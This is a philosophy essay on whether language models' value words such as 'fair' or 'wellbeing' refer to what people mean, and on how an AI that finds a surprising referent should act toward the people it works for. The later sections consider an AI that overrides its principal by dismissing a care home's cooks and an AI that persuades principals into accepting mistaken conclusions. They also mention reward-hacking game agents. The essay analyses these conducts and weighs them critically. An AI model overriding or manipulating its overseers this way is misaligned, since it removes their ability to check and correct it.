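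"Fair" is like these words in some ways. We could teach it with samples, such as dividing a cake equally between two hungry children or paying two people the same wage for the same work. But it is hard to say what another case must share with these samples to count as fair. It might be that people get equal amounts, that they get what they have earned, or that everyone could reasonably agree to the arrangement. These answers differ on what is fair to a worker whose disability makes them slower. Boyd could say that whichever property regulates our use of "fair" determines what counts as fair, and then the word would be reasonably close to a paradigm term.

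However, the model may not need "fair" to be a paradigm term, because it only has to inherit the referent that people's word already has. If Koch is right about continuity, this should work whether causes, naturalness or an idealised description fixed that referent. Inheritance is harder to defend on the practical role view, where reference depends on what each speaker's judgements lead them to do, because a model might write "wrong" without any tendency to blame. A defender could reply that a person incapable of blame can still use "wrong" in the ordinary sense by deferring to others. If expressivists are right, there may be no property to inherit.

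Koch's account of continuity also fits value words less well than names. Developers usually train a model further on human feedback, which is unlikely to change how it uses "Peano" but may well change what it calls "fair" or "harmful". If the new use follows a company's guidelines and departs from how people generally talk, it is less clear that the word still refers to the same thing.

The variety of the training text raises a further difficulty. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model may belong to many speech communities at once, which could make its words less definite. A model learns "fair" both from people who, like Nozick, object to public spending on welfare and from people who think fairness requires it. This mixture is a problem only if the two groups refer to different properties, in which case the model's word may have no single referent.

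### Objections to inheritance

In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, a reply to Koch in the same journal, Green doubts that models use words in just the same way as people. People apologise, give warnings and describe a beach ball in front of them as red, but a model without perception cannot describe the ball as they do. Green still thinks that models produce real words with their standard meanings, because models are sensitive to grammar. A person who knows some Swahili grammar but not the vocabulary can utter "Mbwa anabweka", and the sentence still means that the dog barks. Dust that settled into the same shape would mean nothing, because grammar had no influence on the shape.

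This argument applies to "not" and "might" as well as names, so it should apply to "good" and "fair" without any comparison to "water". It also shows that a speaker's words can have meaning even when the speaker has no idea what they are about, as in the example of the Swahili sentence.

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, argues against what he calls naive externalism, the view that a word's history is enough to determine its referent. The history of "water" explains why the word refers to H2O and not to XYZ, because there was never any XYZ on Earth. But it does not explain why the word refers to H2O and not to oxygen, because oxygen was also present every time anyone pointed at water. Deferring to chemists does not obviously help, because a chemist who asks for a warm water bath and one who is measuring isotopes use the word for slightly different things, and the history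 does not show which use everyone else defers to.

The same problem arises for "fair", since many of the arrangements that people have called fair were also customary, or convenient for the powerful. But Koch can reply that history only has to pass on a referent that something else has already selected. Ostertag's other objection, which bears more directly on Koch, is that the links in Kripke's chain are intentions to preserve reference. Ostertag accepts that models' words could refer if models had such intentions, or if reference did not require deference to other speakers, but doubts that either is true. Koch's reply that training does the same job as these intentions seems reasonable, at least for words whose use later training does not change.

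Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, denies that training connects a model to chains of speakers, because the texts only supply data about which words tend to follow which. Wheeler compares this to counting how often "and" occurs in books by Kant and A. J. Ayer, which can be done while ignoring what either meant. The comparison is not very convincing, because a count discards nearly everything about how Kant wrote, whereas a model has to retain enough to continue his sentences. Wheeler also relies partly on ChatGPT's descriptions of how it works, which are weak evidence.

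Wheeler still thinks that models' sentences can be true or false, because of what their designers intend. A thermostat's display of "70.3 F" is true if that is the temperature, because someone designed the thermostat to show the temperature. Similarly, designers built ChatGPT to give true answers. But designers can be wrong about value words, just as principals can. Suppose they intend "fair" to mean fairness but write guidelines that equate fairness with equal shares. To decide whether the model's word refers to fairness or to equal shares, we would need to know what fixes the referent of the designers' own word.

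Others hold that a model's words refer only after people have trained it with feedback. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, objects that the feedback might happen to leave a model unchanged. Its words would then refer, while those of an identical copy that received no feedback would not. That result is odd, but externalists already accept that Oscar and his duplicate can refer to different things with the same word.

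### What a credit score is about

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) think that externalists have paid too much attention to features that only humans have, such as pointing at things or intending to keep a word's referent. They propose to remove such features from Kripke's account and keep the more general pattern, in which something first connects a symbol to the world and something else preserves the connection.

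Cappelen and Dever's main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network that rates Lucie "high risk" when she applies for a mortgage. The bank can show her the network's roughly 150,000 connections, but they do not explain why the output is about credit risk. Cappelen and Dever say that looking for the answer there is like examining a banknote's atoms to find out why it is worth a dollar, so they look at how the programmers trained the network. People labelled old cases "high risk" or "low risk", and training rewarded the network for matching the labels. This training takes the place of Kripke's baptism and anchors the output to the property of being high risk.

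Suppose Pat, who prepares the cases, mistakenly labels three reliable borrowers "high risk". If the output refers to whatever all the cases with that label have in common, it refers to being either high risk or one of those three people. If it refers to what Pat meant by the label, it refers only to being high risk. Suppose Pat also invents some cases. The people in them never had a loan, so the only standard for labeling them is what Pat thinks.

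What the network's outputs refer to might also depend on the formula used to score its mistakes. Suppose the network gives a high-risk applicant only a 1% probability of being high risk. The penalty is about 1.96 under the Brier score and 2 under log loss, two common formulas. If the network gives a probability of 0.1% instead, the Brier penalty barely changes, to about 2.00, but the log-loss penalty rises to 3. Networks trained with the two formulas therefore learn to avoid different mistakes, and on some versions of the theory their outputs would then refer to different properties.

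Cappelen and Dever choose between versions by asking which would give us the most knowledge when we rely on the system's outputs. This test is sensible for credit risk, because the bank eventually finds out who repaid. It is much harder to apply to a system that rates pay scales as fair or unfair, because nothing that happens later settles who was right. All the cases are therefore rather like the ones Pat invented. We would already have to know a good deal about fairness to say which interpretation gave us knowledge of it.

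A system may also keep changing after its initial training. Cappelen and Dever imagine a cancer detector that keeps adjusting its own categories until it often disagrees with its original labels. It may have become better at detecting cancer, found a more useful medical category, or drifted to some meaningless pattern in blood chemistry. Cappelen and Dever find it plausible that many questions about what such outputs refer to have no answer until speakers decide how to treat them. If a language model changed which things it called fair, we would face the same three possibilities, but we would have no medical tests to tell them apart.

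### Alien contents

In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) explore the possibility that an AI's outputs mean something we have no words for. They imagine a community where people are dying younger and nobody knows why. An AI searches through medical records, weather data, traffic and much else, and identifies a factor present in some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and an area of high pressure. The factor may be real and important without matching any human category. Even if the AI wrote in English, it could be using our words to express its own contents.

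They suggest that we could either look for the nearest thing we can say, as someone who only reports feelings might treat "ouch" as "I am in pain", or learn the AI's category and adopt a word for it. They also argue that an AI's outputs could get their contents from different kinds of facts than human words do. For instance, one can imagine a system in which a state represents whatever it earned reward for detecting. If such a state lay behind a model's use of "fair", it might represent whatever raters liked.

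Cappelen and Dever mainly aim to show that a model could refer to something different from what people refer to. This seems less likely for the words a model writes than for its internal states. When Luke makes a mistake about Peano, we do not suppose that he has a private meaning for the name, because he shares the name with other speakers. A model's internal states are not words in any shared language, so no chain of speakers connects them to anything. The word "fair" in a model's output might therefore refer to fairness even if the state that produced it represented something else.

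### Referring to fairness and caring about it

Suppose a restaurant owner asks a language model to divide an evening's tips among four staff. All four worked equally long and hard, and they had agreed to share the tips equally. The model gives nearly everything to the two waiters and adds, "This division is fair." We can ask four separate questions about this model.

| Question | How to investigate it |
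|---|---|
| Does its word "fair" refer to fairness? | Trace how its use of the word descends from human use |
| Can it tell fair divisions from unfair ones? | Change the hours people worked, then change only their names, and see which changes affect its verdict |
| Do its internal states represent fairness? | Look for a state that varies with how fair the division is, alter it, and see whether the verdict changes |
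| Does its behaviour aim at fairness? | Let it pay out the tips when the owner would prefer an unfair division |

Inheritance can explain only what a model's word refers to. A small, weak model could learn from millions of sentences containing "fair" and still judge divisions no better than chance. Its word would have the same kind of history as Luke's "Peano", and Luke could not tell Peano from Gödel. If the word refers to fairness, that is why the model's sentence about the tips is false. But the argument for inheritance works because it requires little knowledge or ability from the speaker, so it cannot show that the model would recognise a fair division. Even the ability to recognise one does not imply a wish to bring it about, which a swindler may lack.

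Current models are good at the verbal side of telling fair from unfair. Søgaard notes that they match or exceed people on tests of which sentences follow from which. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe an intense debate over whether such performance shows human-like abilities or shallow pattern matching. For fairness, the difference would show up in unfamiliar cases. Some evidence suggests that models' standards are unstable. The 2025 study *One Model, Many Morals* found no common value structure across languages. Fairness presumably does not depend on the language of the question, so a model whose standards changed with the language would be unreliable in at least some languages.

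Søgaard argues that language models are too small to memorise most of their training text, so they must learn something about how things are related. He thinks communicative chains naturally fix what names refer to, while a model's internal picture of the world does this for colour words. What "fair" refers to could be fixed in either way. In 2026, Reblitz-Richardson found a direction for fairness inside models, but it only separated sentences about fairness from neutral ones. "The split was fair" and "the split was unfair" are both about fairness, so a model could have this direction without representing which of them is true.

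The evidence about behaviour is clearer. In the 2026 experiments by Harris and colleagues, a model that could do arithmetic often accepted wrong sums after training that rewarded agreement. Training on slanted articles also made a model less even-handed when the researchers asked it for unbiased ones. It seems unlikely that this training changed what "unbiased" referred to.

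## If the referent is a surprise, should anyone follow it?

Suppose an AI correctly finds what a value word refers to, and its principal is appalled. The director of a retirement home asks the AI to plan everything around the residents' wellbeing. She has always taken wellbeing to be comfort and freedom from worry, so she expects softer chairs and more staff. The AI reports that "wellbeing" refers to having other people rely on you, which she never had in mind. Under its plan, the home would dismiss the cooks, put the residents in charge of the kitchen and have each of them look after a local child in the afternoons. Many residents would be tired and anxious. Few philosophers would accept this account of wellbeing, but assume for now that the AI is right about what the word refers to.

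### What the discovery settles

The AI has at least found out what the director was talking about. When she said that a resident who had not lifted a finger in years was doing splendidly, she was wrong. The discovery may seem to settle the ethical question too, by an argument like this:

1. "Wellbeing" refers to whatever property meets a certain condition, such as Boyd's.
2. Being relied on meets that condition.
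3. So "this resident has high wellbeing" is true if and only if people rely on the resident.
4. So a resident has high wellbeing if and only if people rely on them.

The argument's conclusion is a claim about how to live, and the AI has reached it by studying language. In *Against Metasemantics-First Moral Epistemology*, Hambly and Yeo deny that such an argument can justify its conclusion, even for someone with good reason to believe the premises.

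Their main reason is that people do not accept that a property matters morally until they have checked. They may do this by comparing cases, considering the property directly, or adjusting their principles and judgements to fit one another. Hambly and Yeo think a theory of reference should respect this habit because it is part of how people use moral words, but the argument above contains no such check. The director can therefore reasonably accept every step about the word and still ask why being relied on should matter so much.

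The argument may also be circular. Philosophers often support a theory of reference by showing that it makes our firmest moral judgements true, which assumes that those judgements are true. Hambly and Yeo compare this to a zoo visitor who sees a striped animal, concludes that it is a zebra, and infers that it is not a mule painted with stripes. The stripes are good evidence of a zebra only if the visitor already has reason to rule out painted mules. If moral judgements did support the conclusion about wellbeing, they would support it directly, and the theory of reference would be unnecessary.

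These last two objections apply only when the theory of reference rests on moral judgements, as Hambly and Yeo acknowledge. An AI might instead defend its theory by showing how well it handles "gold" and "green". The director could still insist on a check, and success with "gold" seems a poor reason to dismiss the cooks. Hambly and Yeo also consider an oracle that announces the correct theory of reference. They allow that we could rely on its word, but only because the oracle must itself have checked whether the property is morally relevant. An AI would have to show that it had made the same check.

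Idealised descriptivism partly avoids this problem. If "wellbeing" refers to whatever fits the views people would reach after critical reflection, then finding the referent may involve the checking that Hambly and Yeo require. But then the reflection, rather than the theory of reference, justifies the conclusion, and the same reflection could convince someone who rejected the theory.

### Two words with the same role

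Even if the director does check, and comes to agree that wellbeing is being relied on, a problem raised by Matti Eklund would remain. He introduced it in his book *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017) and restates it in *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts* (2026).

Imagine a second country where directors use the word "wellbeing\*" as ours use "wellbeing", to decide what to want for the people in their care, but their word refers to tranquillity. Our director says that residents who run a kitchen have high wellbeing, and a director there says that the same residents have low wellbeing\*. Both statements are true. If our director adds that homes ought to promote wellbeing, the other can reply, perhaps just as truly, that homes ought\* to promote wellbeing\*, where "ought\*" is that country's counterpart of "ought". If our director cites reasons, the other can cite reasons\*. They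 run their homes differently, yet neither seems able to say what is wrong with the other's terms without using her own.

The Moral Twin Earth argument uses similar communities to attack theories on which the communities' words refer to different things. Eklund instead supposes that the words do refer to different things, and asks which of them to live by.

Many realists would be untroubled, because they hold that some claims about what we ought to do are objectively true, which is compatible with equally objective truths about what we ought\* to do. Eklund is challenging the "ardent realist", who also thinks that reality itself favours some ways of acting. An ardent realist has to say that one of the two sets of concepts is privileged. If "privileged" means that we ought to use it, the other community can say that theirs is privileged\*. If it means having some descriptive feature, such as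 being simpler, we can ask why that feature should decide how anyone lives, and someone else can propose a different one.

The practical role view could solve this problem. If a word's role in guiding decisions fixes its referent, then "wellbeing" and "wellbeing\*" refer to the same thing and one of the directors is mistaken. Eklund doubts that a role could fix a referent, and adds that a similar problem would arise even if it could. A third country might have no counterpart of "wellbeing" and judge lives by, say, how many debts of honour a person has repaid. The director could still wonder which system of concepts to use, though every way of asking that question uses the concepts of one system or another.

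Some expressivists think they can do better than realists. Camil Golub argues that if two communities' concepts really compete, ordinary moral argument can settle which claims are true, and so show that reality favours our use of "ought". Eklund replies that Golub still has to explain why our claims would be true and the other community's false. If he appeals to how the world is, or to how the role of "ought" fixes its referent, a realist could give the same explanation. But expressivism might explain why a question seems to remain once all the facts are known. Perhaps the director is asking what to do, and the answer is a decision rather than a belief. Eklund does not commit to this, and suspects that the further question may be an illusion.

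### Moral status and shmoral status

A similar problem arises in the ethics of AI. A being has moral status if its interests count for their own sake. Suppose one community defines "moral status" so that only carbon-based beings have it. Another community uses "shmoral status" in the same way to decide whose interests to protect, but defines it so that only silicon-based beings have it. Someone from the first community says that a certain AI has no moral status and tries to delete it. Someone from the second says that it has shmoral status and tries to save it. They can agree on every fact about the AI, including what each of their words refers to, and still disagree about whether to delete it.

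One could reply that the world contains real divisions, or joints, and that a good concept follows them. But the difference between carbon and silicon is also real, and it is hard to see how chemistry could settle whose interests count. A realist might therefore distinguish descriptive joints, which matter for explaining what happens, from normative joints, which would be real divisions in value. The realist could then claim that "moral status" follows a normative joint and "shmoral status" does not.

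Even if normative joints exist, we may not have to follow them. When we learn that a division is a normative joint, we learn one more fact about the world, and we can still ask why we should treat anyone differently because of it. The realist may answer that we simply ought to follow such joints, but then the second community can say that it ought\* to follow different ones.

This seems a serious problem for anyone who hopes that an AI could look up whose interests count. But we can still criticize the two communities' policies by arguing that a being made of silicon might suffer, and that suffering is a reason to spare it. This is an ordinary moral argument, and its success does not depend on how nature divides into kinds.

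### A realism that leaves the choice open

Realists need not claim that knowing the facts would spare us from making decisions. In *Good as usual* (2025), Williamson argues that values and norms are much like other features of reality, and that we can know and describe them in similar ways. In *Moral Anti-Exceptionalism* (2021), he assumes by default that value words work as other words do, and puts the burden of proof on those who disagree. The sentence "Four good nurses helped" combines a number, a value word and a description, so a single theory of meaning has to cover all of them. On the theory he prefers, any meaningful predicate corresponds to a property, so there is a property of being in the wrong, just as there is one of being a triangle.

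Sharon Street objected that another community's attitudes might attach "good" to a different natural property, and that nothing independent of both communities' attitudes would show whose sense of the word was better. Williamson replies that the truth of what either community says would still not depend on its attitudes. If we had used the numeral "2" to mean three, the formula *E* = *mc*² would have been false, but physics would have been the same. Likewise, two communities could use "good" for different properties and both state truths that hold whatever anyone feels.

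Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, accepts nearly all of this and thinks that realism of this kind is easy to establish, but he objects that it does not settle what to do. Someone who had lived in both communities might know everything about what we ought to do and about what we ought\* to do, and still have to choose between them. Showing that everyone's word "ought" refers to the same property would not help, because even someone who knew everything about what words refer to could not resolve the dilemma by reporting those facts.

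A realist could appeal to naturalness. Clarke-Doane answers with Eklund's example of two communities that use "tasty" for different properties. If all the food that one community likes contains a certain chemical element, the property it calls "tasty" may be the more natural one, but nobody would conclude that this community has better taste. Another realist might say that knowing what one ought to do is the same as having settled what to do. Clarke-Doane replies that if "settled" describes a fact, there is a rival fact about what is settled\*. If it expresses a commitment, then a commitment has closed the question, as expressivists say. He also doubts that we always need value judgements to decide what to do. Someone who sees a child drowning needs to know that the child will die without help and that they can provide it, but need not also establish that helping would be good.

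The argument is convincing against a realist who expects knowledge alone to end deliberation, but Williamson does not need to claim that it does. It is less clear how often anyone faces the choice Clarke-Doane describes. If the director becomes convinced that being relied on is good for her residents, she will probably act on that belief without wondering about wellbeing\*. An AI is in a different position because it may understand many communities' concepts equally well, and somebody has to decide which of them it will act on.

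### Whether the knowledge would move an AI

Dung argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that an AI could understand morality without wanting to be moral. If so, high intelligence alone is not a good reason to leave that decision to an AI. According to Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Critics reply that good moral reasoning may depend on the same abilities as other good reasoning, so a superintelligence should be good at it too. Dung grants that a superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world. But if it only wants paperclips, it has no motive to change its goal to fit its own conclusions, since it would then make fewer paperclips.

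Olle Häggström had described a more direct route from knowledge to good behaviour. It assumes that there are objective moral truths, that a superintelligence could know them, and that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. The last assumption is a strong form of moral internalism. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% towards internalism, so neither is a fringe opinion. But many internalists hold only a weaker version, in which the motivation depends on being rational or psychologically normal, or other motives can outweigh it.

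Dung argues that even the strong version offers no protection. Internalists accept that someone could teach moral philosophy brilliantly and be unmoved by it, but they say that such a person is not making genuine moral judgements. They would have to say the same of a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then kills everyone, but describing it that way does not make such a machine less likely.

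The retirement-home AI could know what "wellbeing" refers to without caring about it, a possibility Boyd had already allowed for a non-human mind. Dung adds some evidence from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it. Game-playing systems have learned to collect points by moving in circles until the game ends, so skill at earning a reward does not depend on whether the reward makes sense. Dung leaves open whether this holds for the wide range of abilities a superintelligence would need. If it does, designers have to choose what the AI will do once it knows what "wellbeing" refers to.

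### Rebuilding an old concept

A discovery that seems to destroy a value can leave it intact. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* imagines people who value warmth for its own sake, in the world and not just as a feeling. They learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Picturing particles in motion gives them no feeling of warmth, so they might despair that real heat does not exist. Arbital recommends that they go on valuing heat as before. If something we care about turns out to consist of parts arranged in a certain way, we should by default care about parts arranged that way. The same advice applies to someone who fears that happiness is worthless because it is only neurons firing.

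This is a recommendation about what to value, not a theory of reference. The difference is clear when the old concept included a mistake. Suppose the same people had believed heat was a fluid called caloric, and had decided that caloric was what made warmth valuable. On learning that caloric doesn't exist, they could go back to the feelings they had before they adopted the theory and connect those feelings to what heat really is. That seems better than giving up on warmth or looking for whatever in the universe most resembles caloric, perhaps electricity. Arbital suggests the same approach for someone who identified goodness with what God commands and then stopped believing in God.

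The director can ask where her own theory came from. Perhaps she equated wellbeing with comfort because she had spent thirty years looking after exhausted people who said they wanted only rest, and she assumed everyone was like them. If so, she could go back to her concern for the residents and ask what it should attach to, now that she knows more about them. A useful test from Arbital is to imagine having always known the truth. A director who had grown up among busy, needed old people might find the AI's plan ordinary.

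Arbital leaves open how far back an AI should go in a person's moral thinking. It could keep the person's explicit moral theories wherever possible, keep only those reached by sound reasoning, or start again from the feelings beneath them. Most explicit theories may be incoherent or worse, but some of the best came from dubious premises. For example, the belief that God created all souls equal helped turn people against slavery, so an AI that discarded everything built on that belief might also discard the opposition to slavery.

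Arbital's tentative answer is to let one person look at the result, and to reject it if that person recoils in horror. It also raises the objection that the ancient Greeks might have recoiled from a future in which people cared so little for a glorious death in battle.

### Three policies for the AI

The AI at the retirement home could follow the referent, follow the director's description, or follow what she endorses on being told.

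If the AI follows the referent, it dismisses the cooks whatever the director says. This policy works best when a principal's theory is cruel or foolish, because the AI can act on the truth without permission. But nobody can tell from outside whether the AI has found the referent or only thinks it has, and it would override the director with equal confidence in both cases. The policy is risky even if the AI has found the referent. On some theories of reference, as Sinhababu argued, a long enough history of prejudice could make "right" refer to something vile. If Eklund and Clarke-Doane are correct, the AI would also be treating a fact about a word as if it settled what to do.

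An AI that follows the description buys the softer chairs. The director can predict what it will do and object in time, and she gets what she thought she was asking for. But the residents may be comfortable and lonely for years, no matter how much evidence the AI collects that they are unhappy. The policy also fails when nothing fits the description. If there were no God, an AI told to promote whatever God commands would have nothing to do, or would look for the nearest substitute.

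Under the remaining policy, the AI explains what it has found and acts only on what she accepts. She might reject the plan outright, or agree that the residents need to be needed but keep the cooks. This fits the idea that a decision remains once the facts are known. The policy also works if "wellbeing" refers to nothing definite, because she can endorse a plan without settling what the word means. It relies on her being better at recognising good surprises than bad ones, and on the AI not interfering with that ability.

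Some invented figures illustrate how much this matters. Suppose an AI brings its principals 100 surprising conclusions about what their value words refer to, 70 of them correct and 30 mistaken. When the AI presents the evidence plainly, they accept 60% of the correct conclusions and 20% of the mistaken ones. When it argues as persuasively as it can, they accept 90% of both.

| How the AI presents its conclusions | Correct ones accepted | Mistaken ones accepted | Share of accepted conclusions that are correct |
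|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly | 42 | 6 | 87.5% |
| As persuasively as it can | 63 | 27 | 70% |

If the AI presents its conclusions plainly, asking the principals removes most of the mistakes, but they also reject 28 correct conclusions. If it presents them persuasively, the principals feel consulted, but the conclusions they accept are no more reliable than the AI's were before it asked. Designers would therefore have to limit how the AI argues, which is difficult because even an honest summary has to put some facts first.

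The director's endorsement also does not show that the residents, who would do the cooking, agree. The AI could suggest that volunteers run the kitchen for a month before anyone loses a job, and then ask them and the director whether they want to continue. That would protect against a mistaken theory of reference and against a director who is too easily persuaded or appalled. It works because the home can rehire its cooks. A trial period would not help if an AI persuaded its principal that silicon-based minds had no moral status and the principal had them deleted, because the deletion could not be undone.
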